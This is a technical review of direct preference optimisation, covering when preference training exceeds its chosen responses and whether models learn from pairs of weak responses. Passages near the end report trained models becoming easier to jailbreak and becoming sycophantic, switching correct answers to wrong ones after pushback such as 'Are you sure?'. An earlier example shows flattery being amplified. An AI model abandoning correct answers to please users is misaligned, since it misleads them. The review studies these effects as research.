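The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its total over all responses gives probabilities. A response becomes more likely compared with others if it is relatively more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whatever the reason. The formula holds even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes that the policy can express any distribution.

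Ordinary labelling breaks the independence assumption, because whether a response wins depends on its opponent. Suppose half of a model's responses are good, and a labeller compares two at a time, always preferring a good one to a bad one and otherwise choosing at random. Then 75% of the chosen responses and 25% of the rejected ones are good. At β = 1 the formula gives a policy whose responses are good 90% of the time, which here understates how good a policy DPO can produce. The DPO loss keeps falling as that share approaches 100%, because no bad response ever beats a good one.

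### Overshooting the chosen responses

The argument for a ceiling relies on a special case of the formula. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, p_rejected cancels π_ref and the optimal policy is exactly p_chosen. Pan and colleagues add that expecting a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones would be unreasonable.

The optimal policy is different at other values of β. Suppose good responses make up 50% of the reference policy's output, 50% of the rejected responses and 60% of the chosen ones. The ratio p_chosen / p_rejected is 1.2 for good responses and 0.8 for bad ones, so training multiplies the odds of a good response by 1.5 to the power 1/β.

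| β | Share of good responses after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1% |
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% |

Pan and colleagues use a β of 0.1 in their experiments. At that setting, the optimal policy is far better than the average chosen response.

The choice of rejected responses can also make the policy better than the chosen responses. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proves that if the chosen responses come from the reference policy, exactly one distribution of rejected responses leads DPO to a given target policy. In the example, chosen responses that are 50% good and rejected responses that are 40% good again give a policy that is 98.3% good at β = 0.1. The chosen responses are then no better than what the model already writes, a situation that *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) explores with real models.

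### Beating the average and beating the best

Exceeding the average chosen response is a much weaker achievement than exceeding the best one. The formula assigns zero probability to any response that occurs among the rejected responses but never among the chosen ones. For a response in neither group, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined. The optimal policy can therefore produce the best chosen response much more often than it occurs in the dataset, but it cannot produce a better one.

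Even so, the optimal policy can be much better than the typical chosen response. Suppose quality is a number, and the reference policy's responses and the rejected responses both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chosen responses have the same spread and a mean of 0.25. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy has a mean of 2.5, so its average response is better than 98.8% of the chosen ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO improved on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogues, and this too was an improvement over the typical chosen response.

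Such a large shift needs a lot of data, because the guarantee for χPO would require a number of pairs proportional to the averaged coverage constant, which is about 520 for this policy. Overshooting also amplifies any difference between the chosen and rejected responses, good or bad. If 60% of the chosen responses, 50% of the rejected ones and 50% of the reference policy's responses open with flattery, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 opens with flattery 98.3% of the time.

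A model can exceed the best chosen response only by generalising to responses that nobody compared. The three-response example with shared features shows that this is possible, but Pan and colleagues' formula does not account for such generalisation because it treats every response separately.

### Varying the chosen and rejected responses

Pan and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. They gathered five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst according to their scores.

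One series always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the quality of the rejected response. The other always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the quality of the chosen response. The table shows the UltraFeedback results on AlpacaEval 2 as length-corrected win rates against a fixed baseline model, averaged over three runs.

| Chosen / rejected | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Win rate |
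|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 12.7% |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen responses by 4.0 points on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 10.7 percentage points, while worsening the rejected responses by 5.3 points raised it by only 2.9 percentage points. Per point of score, improving the chosen responses had about five times as much effect on the win rate.

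Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend as the quality of the rejected responses changes. That is true of Open Assistant 2, where the win rate stayed between 19.2% and 20.9%. On UltraFeedback, however, the win rate rose slightly each time the rejected responses got worse, as did the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

These results don't establish a ceiling. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the chosen responses themselves beat the AlpacaEval baseline, so we can't tell whether the trained model does better than them. Even training on the second-worst of five responses doubled the model's win rate, but we don't know whether those responses were better or worse than the model's own.

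### Quality and the size of the gap

When the rejected response is always the worst of the five, a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two. To separate the effects of quality and gap, Pan and colleagues built four UltraFeedback datasets in which the chosen responses were of high or low quality and the gap was large or small. They made two more by keeping the chosen responses of one dataset and taking the rejected responses from another.

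| Dataset | Mean score, chosen | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Raising the quality of the chosen responses added 8.7 or 7.1 percentage points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses was roughly constant. A larger gap added 1.4 or 0.8 points when the chosen responses were identical. The paper's comparisons of the original large-gap and small-gap datasets show gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses in these datasets also differ in quality, so part of that gain is not due to the gap.

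This asymmetry doesn't come directly from the formula, in which the two distributions have equal and opposite effects. Pan and colleagues attribute it to how little the chosen and rejected responses overlap. If responses like the rejected ones hardly ever occur among the chosen ones, replacing them with even worse responses changes little, because training suppresses both the original rejected responses and the worse ones. This explanation assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are clearly different.

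When they are not, the rejected responses can matter more than the chosen ones. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) started from the same model and also used UltraFeedback prompts. They collected responses from 30 open models, selected pairs in different ways and ran DPO on each resulting dataset. A language model scored the responses from 1 to 5.

| How the pairs were selected | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
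|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses that both seem likely to be the best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 3.7 points |
| Two random responses | 4.52 | 3.56 | 7.7 points |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 28.9 points |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 4.55 | 2.92 | 31.6 points |

Pairs of two strong responses had nearly the highest chosen scores and produced the smallest gain. The random pairs and the Qwen pairs had almost the same chosen scores, but the Qwen pairs produced four times the gain. Restricting the pool to the 15 largest models hurt performance substantially. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did about as well as all 30.

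Diminishing returns could explain part of the conflict between the two studies. A pair needs some contrast, and once it has enough, improving the chosen response helps more than making the rejected one worse. But the random pairs already had a gap of almost one point on a five-point scale. The Qwen pairs may have worked better because they always contrast the same two models, so the differences are consistent and the ratio in the formula is far from 1. Scores near 5 may also hide real differences between strong responses.

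*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues the opposite, that better rejected responses make pairs more informative. DPO gives a pair almost no weight once the model separates it by a wide margin, which happens sooner when the difference in quality is obvious. The argument is correct about the loss, but every pair starts with a margin of zero, so the model can learn a good deal from an easy pair before its weight becomes negligible. The results by Melikidze and colleagues suggest that for DPO, this early learning usually helps more than the extra updates from a close pair. For two variants, IPO and SimPO, random pairs did much better than they did for DPO, but only with large datasets.

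### When DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

There is one setting in which the chosen responses do set a ceiling on average quality. Pan and colleagues consider a fixed set of chosen responses, perhaps written by experts, with rejected responses that come from the current policy throughout training. They prove that DPO then behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The gradient of the DPO loss is

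−β · average of σ( r_r − r_c ) · [ ∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x) ]

When the implicit rewards r_c and r_r are close together, σ( r_r − r_c ) is about one half for every pair. The contribution of the rejected responses is then an average of ∇ log π over the policy's own output, and this average is always zero:

Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others, so the changes cancel when the policy itself supplies the sample. Only the chosen responses remain. With a first correction for the changing weight, the loss becomes approximately

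(β / 2) · [ −average of log π(y_c | x) + (β / 2) · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ]

The first term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, and the second is a weak penalty for leaving the reference policy. The approximation replaces the logistic function with a straight line, which is accurate only for small margins. At a margin of 2, the straight line gives a pair no weight, while the true weight factor is 0.12. With β at 0.1, a 200-token preferred response reaches that margin if its log probability rises by an average of 0.1 per token and the rejected response's log probability doesn't change.

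The optimal-policy formula leads to nearly the same conclusion without this approximation. Putting the current policy in the place of p_rejected and solving for it gives

π(y | x) ∝ p_chosen(y | x)^(1/(1+β)) · π_ref(y | x)^(β/(1+β))

In the earlier example with β at 0.1, 59.1% of this policy's responses are good, just short of the 60% among the chosen responses. When the rejected responses came from the original reference policy, the figure was 98.3%. The overshoot disappears because the rejected responses improve along with the model, until there is hardly any difference between chosen and rejected responses left to amplify.

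Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use a similar scheme in rounds, with the previous round's model writing the rejected responses and serving as the new reference policy. They prove that training stops changing the model only when its distribution matches that of the chosen responses, and they acknowledge that this imposes a ceiling. In their experiment, the first two rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by 2.7 and 1.3 points, and the gains then shrank towards zero. The plateau fits the theory, but the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, not how closely the model matches the chosen responses.

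The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches this resting point. If every round minimised the loss exactly at β = 0.1, 98.3% of the model's responses in the example would be good after the first round, but almost all would be bad after the second, because good responses would have become more common among the rejected ones. Exact minimisation converges only if β is above 0.5. Real training takes small steps and stops early, which makes such swings less likely.

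Pan and colleagues tested their result by training on the best responses in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO against on-policy rejected responses. The table also includes their ordinary DPO run on UltraFeedback, which used the worst responses as the rejected ones. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Training on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
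|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, on-policy rejected responses | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst rejected responses | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The first two rows are close, as the theorem predicts. They also show that imitating the best responses produced most of the AlpacaEval gain. But on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, DPO with the worst rejected responses scored three to five points higher than fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. The rejected responses therefore improved results on those tests beyond what imitation achieved, an effect that the training recipe in *Olmo 3* also relies on.

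### Mixing in on-policy responses

Pan and colleagues also replaced part of an existing dataset with pairs that included the model's own responses. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the untrained model wrote eight responses and the reward model picked the best. If that response scored higher than the original chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise, it became the rejected response.

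With high-quality chosen responses, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when 10% of the pairs were on-policy, and to 39.2% at 20%. This effect was larger than that of any change in the quality of the rejected responses in the other experiments. GSM8K also improved slightly, while TruthfulQA fell by about two points. With low-quality chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%, respectively. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data can amplify good chosen responses but cannot make up for poor ones.

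The size of the smaller gain is uncertain because the paper's entry for the low-quality data combines the mean score of the medium responses with the win rate of the low responses. Without on-policy data, the win rate was 25.8% for the low responses and 26.7% for the medium ones. It is also unclear how much of either gain came from improvements in the chosen responses. The procedure allows the model's own response to become the chosen one, yet the paper reports the same chosen scores with and without on-policy data.

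### How the experiments measure quality

"Quality" in these experiments means the score from a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Pan and colleagues accept that the scores estimate human preferences imperfectly, but they needed one scale for responses from many sources. When they compared the reward model with a language-model judge, the two disagreed on 10,000 prompts, and DPO worked better on data that the reward model had selected. Melikidze and colleagues provide some indirect support for using a reward model, since a later Skywork model scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2 and the best language-model judge they tested scored 74.4%.

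This shows that the scores are useful for selecting training data, but not that they measure what people value. If the reward model and the AlpacaEval judge both score a certain style highly, choosing the highest-scoring responses will train the model to write in that style and raise its win rate, even if people would see little improvement. This is a real concern because going from low to best chosen responses on UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points, but GSM8K by only 1.1 and MMLU by 3.4.

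AlpacaEval 2 corrects for one known bias, judges' tendency to favour longer answers. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and uses this to remove the effect of length. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. That correlation covers many different models, so it is less informative about a difference of two or three points between versions of the same model.

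When Melikidze and colleagues repeated IPO and SimPO training with five random seeds, the AlpacaEval score had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If DPO varies as much, an average of three runs has a standard error of about 2 points. The 10.7-point effect of the chosen responses would be much larger than that error, but the 2.9-point effect of the rejected responses could be due to chance.

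## Learning from pairs in which both responses are weak

Good chosen responses are expensive, and for tasks too hard for today's models there may be no source of them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Scott Geng and colleagues, tests the cheaper option of training a model on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. Fine-tuning on such responses makes the model worse, but Geng and colleagues found that training it to prefer the better response in each pair can improve it, sometimes as much as training on pairs built with far stronger models. Later studies have reproduced the effect in some models but not in others, and the failures may be related to differences between the two responses other than quality.

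### The hypothesis

Geng and colleagues write μ(x, y) for the utility of a response y to a prompt x, which can be any quantity the designer wants to increase. The quality delta of a pair is the utility of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For a given model M, the hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with a positive delta that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response's utility is no higher than M can already achieve, so fine-tuning M on it does harm or at best no good.
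2. Preference training on the pair still improves M, to a level above the utility of the chosen response.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. It doesn't imply that every pair with a positive delta is useful, and some turn out not to be.

Under Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy, a model can improve by training on pairs in which both responses are, on average, worse than its own. Suppose 80% of the reference policy's responses are good, compared with 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives good responses 90% of the time, whereas imitating the chosen responses would lower that to 60%.

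Geng and colleagues found the same pattern in a pilot experiment with real models. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses from models that people rated about as highly as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or higher, then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the remaining data. DPO raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 54.0. For the 8-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5 and fine-tuning lowered it to 56.1.

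### Counting bold headings

To control utility exactly, Geng and colleagues defined it as the number of bold section headings in a response. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them on average. The researchers had the same model write responses with a fixed number of sections, checked the counts with a program, and trained on the results.

| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections after training |
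|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

The result depends on which response is labelled as preferred. The model learned to write more sections when three were preferred to two and fewer when the preference was reversed, while pairs with equal section counts changed almost nothing.

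By the chosen definition of utility, the model improved almost fourteenfold. But in Geng and colleagues' sample response, nearly every word is a bold heading, and the number of headings has gone from 5 to 89. Readers would hardly call this an improvement. The pairs favour more headings but include no response with too many, so they don't determine where to stop. The pancake model overshot in the same way when it went from half a teaspoon of salt to a full one.

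The training settings also made overshooting easy. The loss divides each log ratio by the response's length in tokens, with β at 5 or 10. For a 500-token response, this is equivalent to a β of 0.01 or 0.02 without the division, which holds the model only weakly to the reference policy. Even fine-tuning overshot when the responses had nine sections. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can move beyond both responses in a pair, but poor evidence that this makes it better. Moving beyond them helps only if quality keeps rising in the direction the pairs indicate. Overshooting is less of a risk when the pairs differ in correctness rather than in number of headings, because an answer cannot be too correct.

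### Weaker teachers for an 8-billion-parameter model

The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. It comes from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe whose preference data rely on responses from models with at least 70 billion parameters and on judgments by GPT-4o. The judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced all the responses, and they used no judge. One small model wrote every chosen response, and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks.

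| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Tülu model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The difference between 63.4 and 63.0 is too small to matter, especially since both figures come from the best of several random seeds. Matching the original data is still impressive, because GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses 3.98. The recipe also worked on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 after training on its own original data.

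Calling the 3B Qwen model "weak" needs some qualification. It is about as good as the Tülu model on average, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the Tülu model started at 31.2. Qwen was ahead on seven of the eleven benchmarks, which account for about 85% of the total gain, so some of that gain could be ordinary learning from a better teacher.

The 1.5B pair is a cleaner test because the model that wrote its chosen responses beats the Tülu model only on MATH. The Tülu model still improved on eight of the other ten benchmarks. On GSM8K, for example, its score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although the model that wrote the chosen responses scores 66.2. Its scores on the two coding benchmarks fell.

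In a further test, the chosen responses could not be better than what the trained model already wrote, because that model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote them. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. DPO raised the average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed, and to 62.7 with fine-tuning on the model's own responses. The drop with reversed labels makes it unlikely that preference training would have helped regardless of which responses were preferred. This test ruled out better chosen responses most strictly, but its 0.4-point gain was also the smallest and could be partly luck.

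### How large the delta has to be

Geng and colleagues then paired responses from all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. This gave 21 datasets with the same prompts. They used GPT-4o to score 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale and compared each dataset's average delta with performance after training on it. Performance rose with the delta until the delta reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve.

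Two datasets made the student (the model in training) worse. Both took their chosen responses from the 72B model and their rejected responses from the 32B or the 14B model. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this does most damage when both responses are far better than the student's own, because the student then unlearns good behaviour. If so, a rejected response can be too good for the student, however good the chosen one is.

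### Why two weak teachers can point towards the truth

A proof for a much simpler learner shows how this can work. The student sorts points x in a d-dimensional space into two classes, and a point's correct class depends on which side of a plane it lies on. A vector θ* perpendicular to the plane describes the correct rule. The student and two teachers are also vectors, and each model's accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*. A model at 36° is right 80% of the time, and one at 90° does no better than chance.

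Both teachers label every point with a 0 or a 1. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label y_c and lowers that of the worse teacher's label y_r, using a simplified loss without DPO's logistic function. The step for a single point is then proportional to

(y_c − y_r) · x

If the teachers agree, the two effects cancel and nothing happens. If they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's answer. Averaged over points from a standard normal distribution, the step is proportional to

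θ_c − θ_r

where both teachers' vectors have length one. The student thus moves in a straight line, away from the worse teacher and towards the better one.

Let α_0, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student and the teachers make with θ*. The part of the step that points along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however poor both are. The rest of the step consists of the teachers' errors. The student improves at first if

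(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²) > α_0 · (e_0 · e_Δ)

Here e_0 is the student's error, the part of its vector perpendicular to θ*, and e_Δ is the corresponding part of θ_c − θ_r. The product e_0 · e_Δ measures how much the teachers' errors line up with the student's.

In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so this product is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least nine in ten randomly drawn pairs of teachers will improve the student once d exceeds 2,000. But if the better teacher makes the same kind of error as the student and the worse one does not, the left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.38, so the student gets worse from the first step.

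The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not necessarily a large one. The student's accuracy at each stage follows from the geometry. In the table, the student's errors are unrelated to those of either teacher.

| Stage of training | Teachers' errors unrelated to each other | Teachers' errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Best point | 80.2% | 87.4% |
| After unlimited training | 57.0% | 85.0% |

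If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, the student gains very little before the errors outweigh the improvement, and if training continues it ends up worse than both teachers. When the teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction and the student gains much more. This may be one reason to take both responses from the same model family, although the result is for a linear classifier, which is very different from a language model. The need to stop early does seem to apply to language models too. *Olmo 3* treats the size of the preference dataset as an important setting because stopping early gave better models.

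### Random and systematic errors

The same calculation shows which label errors matter. If someone swaps the teachers' labels on a random 20% of the points, the average step becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times as long but keeps its direction, so the student only needs more data. But an error built into the way a teacher classifies belongs to e_Δ, which is the same in every batch. More data only make the estimate of it more precise, and longer training takes the student further in the wrong direction.

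A student can improve even when many of the individual labels are wrong. Two teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, with unrelated errors, disagree on 46% of examples, and the better teacher is right on only 61% of those. Nearly four in ten of the pairs that affect training therefore favour the wrong response.

The size rule for language models makes many such mistakes, since the larger model sometimes gives the worse answer. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead, the trained model averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. Either most of the disagreements were random and averaged out, or GPT-4o's labels contained errors of their own. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote longer answers, and language-model judges tend to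 favour length.

The size rule was systematically wrong for safety. The 3B Qwen model resisted 57.6% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, while the 1.5B model resisted 71.1%, so preferring the larger model meant preferring the one that was easier to jailbreak. Training on these pairs lowered the Tülu model's resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%. Training on the original data also lowered it, to 79.1%, so the choice of teachers can explain only part of the drop.

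### Reasoning models

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested whether weak pairs also help models that write out long solutions step by step. Their student, Nemotron-8B, solved 61.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The chosen solutions came from s1-7B, which solved 18.5%, and the rejected ones from s1-3B, which solved 4.8%. Nobody checked whether the chosen or rejected solutions were correct.

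For comparison, they built pairs from solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, with a correct solution chosen and an incorrect one rejected. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions improved the student when the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and made it worse when they came from s1-7B. DPO improved the student by similar amounts in both cases.

Lee and colleagues used s1-3B for all the rejected solutions and increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Science and coding scores rose as the chosen models improved, but mathematics scores hardly changed. They recommend making the gap between the two models as large as possible. But because the rejected model was fixed, a larger gap also meant better chosen solutions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effect of better chosen solutions.

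Another experiment casts some doubt on whether the delta is the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues took correct and incorrect solutions by a single model, Nemotron-4B, and trained the student on all four combinations of chosen and rejected solution. Choosing correct solutions over incorrect ones raised the average mathematics score the most, from 71.1% to 73.0%. Choosing incorrect solutions over other incorrect ones raised it the least, to 71.9%. Even choosing incorrect solutions over correct ones raised it by an amount between these two.

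Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This would explain gains from pairs of incorrect solutions if one was better reasoned. It doesn't easily explain gains from the reversed pairs, since a model's incorrect solutions are unlikely to be better reasoned than its correct ones. Some of the gain may not depend on which response is labelled better. For instance, the team kept the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to favour the trained models. A run with random labels would help settle this.

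Their data-selection experiment gives better evidence that the quality of reasoning matters. A language model rated each solution on five criteria, such as whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences on one of these criteria did about as well as training on all 16,500. Coherence between steps was the most reliable criterion for choosing pairs.

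### What OLMo 3 gained and what it picked up

The *Olmo 3* team used the method at full scale. For the reasoning models, they built 200,000 pairs with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses had made their model worse. DPO on the pairs improved it on most benchmarks, as these scores for the 32B Olmo 3 model show.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | Qwen3 32B |
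|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 88.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 86.5 |

Qwen3 32B scored higher than the student on all five benchmarks, so this is not really learning from two weak responses. It meets only the fine-tuning part of the first condition.

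For the version without long reasoning, *Olmo 3* combines such pairs with others that a judge selected from a pool of models, and reports that each kind adds something the other lacks. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the 7-billion-parameter model also became more likely to abandon correct answers at this stage. When they objected in various ways (such as "Are you sure?") to factual answers it had got right, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

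The pairs built by size caused most of the problem. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, so choosing the larger model's response consistently means choosing the model that gives in more. To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained students on responses from 15 different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

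Inspecting individual pairs would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly accepted the correction. Chosen responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones, and removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method flagged as most responsible made no real difference. The signal seems to be a slight tendency across the whole dataset which, like the error term e_Δ in the proof, is invisible at any single point but adds up because it always has the same direction. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase, so the contrast between chosen and rejected responses amplified a trait along with the skills it was meant to teach.

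### When style gives the label away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a fixed pair of generators always creates such side effects. Take any feature of style, such as bulleted lists, and suppose it appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's responses and a share p_r of the rejected model's. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the responses, can identify the chosen one with accuracy

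1/2 + 1/2 · | p_c − p_r |

If the larger model uses lists in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, only the chosen response has a list in 56% of pairs and only the rejected one in 6%. Picking the response with a list, and guessing on the other 38% of pairs, therefore gives the right answer 75% of the time. This accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so more pairs from the same two models don't help. With many generators, the more list-prone model is sometimes the chosen one and sometimes the rejected one, so the differences tend to cancel unless better models really write more lists.

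Several features together can distinguish chosen from rejected responses even better than one feature alone. On school mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features, without any information about length or correctness. It ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for another.

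The proof shows that a shortcut is available, but not that DPO uses it or that using it is harmful. Curci and colleagues rely on training results to support those two claims. They started from a dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT that contained responses written by many models and ranked by a judge. They then replaced these responses with ones from a single pair of models. The table shows the average change on four benchmarks.

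| Source of responses (chosen over rejected) | Average change |
|---|---|
| Original data, many models and a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Average of the five pairs | −0.14 |

The original data also beat data from the pair of Qwen3 4B and 0.6B for all six other students, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Students trained on single-pair data learned to rank their training pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often, but their benchmark scores improved less. A shortcut would produce this pattern, although responses from two very unequal models are also easier to rank for legitimate reasons.

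These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, and the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the conflict. Curci and colleagues measured instruction following, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics, and Geng and colleagues' Tülu model had gained between 7 and 11 points on those four benchmarks from the responses of a single pair of weak models. The students in the two studies differ in size, and the generators differ more. In Curci and colleagues' study, most of the models that produced the chosen responses were far stronger than the student, so the study tests the use of one fixed pair of generators more than it tests learning from weak responses.

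In the three pairs that lowered the average, even the rejected model solved far more GSM8K problems than the student, at 67% or 80% compared with 52%. This resembles the harmful pairs that combined the 72B Qwen model with the 32B or 14B one, where training pushed the student away from responses better than its own. But the pattern did not hold for another student, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, for which the two OLMo 2 pairs were the best of the five even though their rejected model was also ahead of that student.

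Curci and colleagues tested their explanation by mixing responses from nine models in three tiers of ability, again without a judge. If the main problem was having too few generators, this should have recovered most of the loss.

| Student | Average single pair | Nine models, no judge | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
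| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Diversity closed between 16% and 39% of the gap for three students and none of it for the fourth. The judge could plausibly explain the rest. GPT-4o's labels did not help Geng and colleagues, but in their setup the judge could only decide which of two given responses was better. A judge that picks from the responses of a pool of models can also find a better response to use as the chosen one.

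### How much better chosen responses add

Pan and colleagues claim that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, but weak pairs helped in their experiments too, even when the chosen response was the second-worst of five. The two studies disagree about how much more can be gained by improving the chosen responses.

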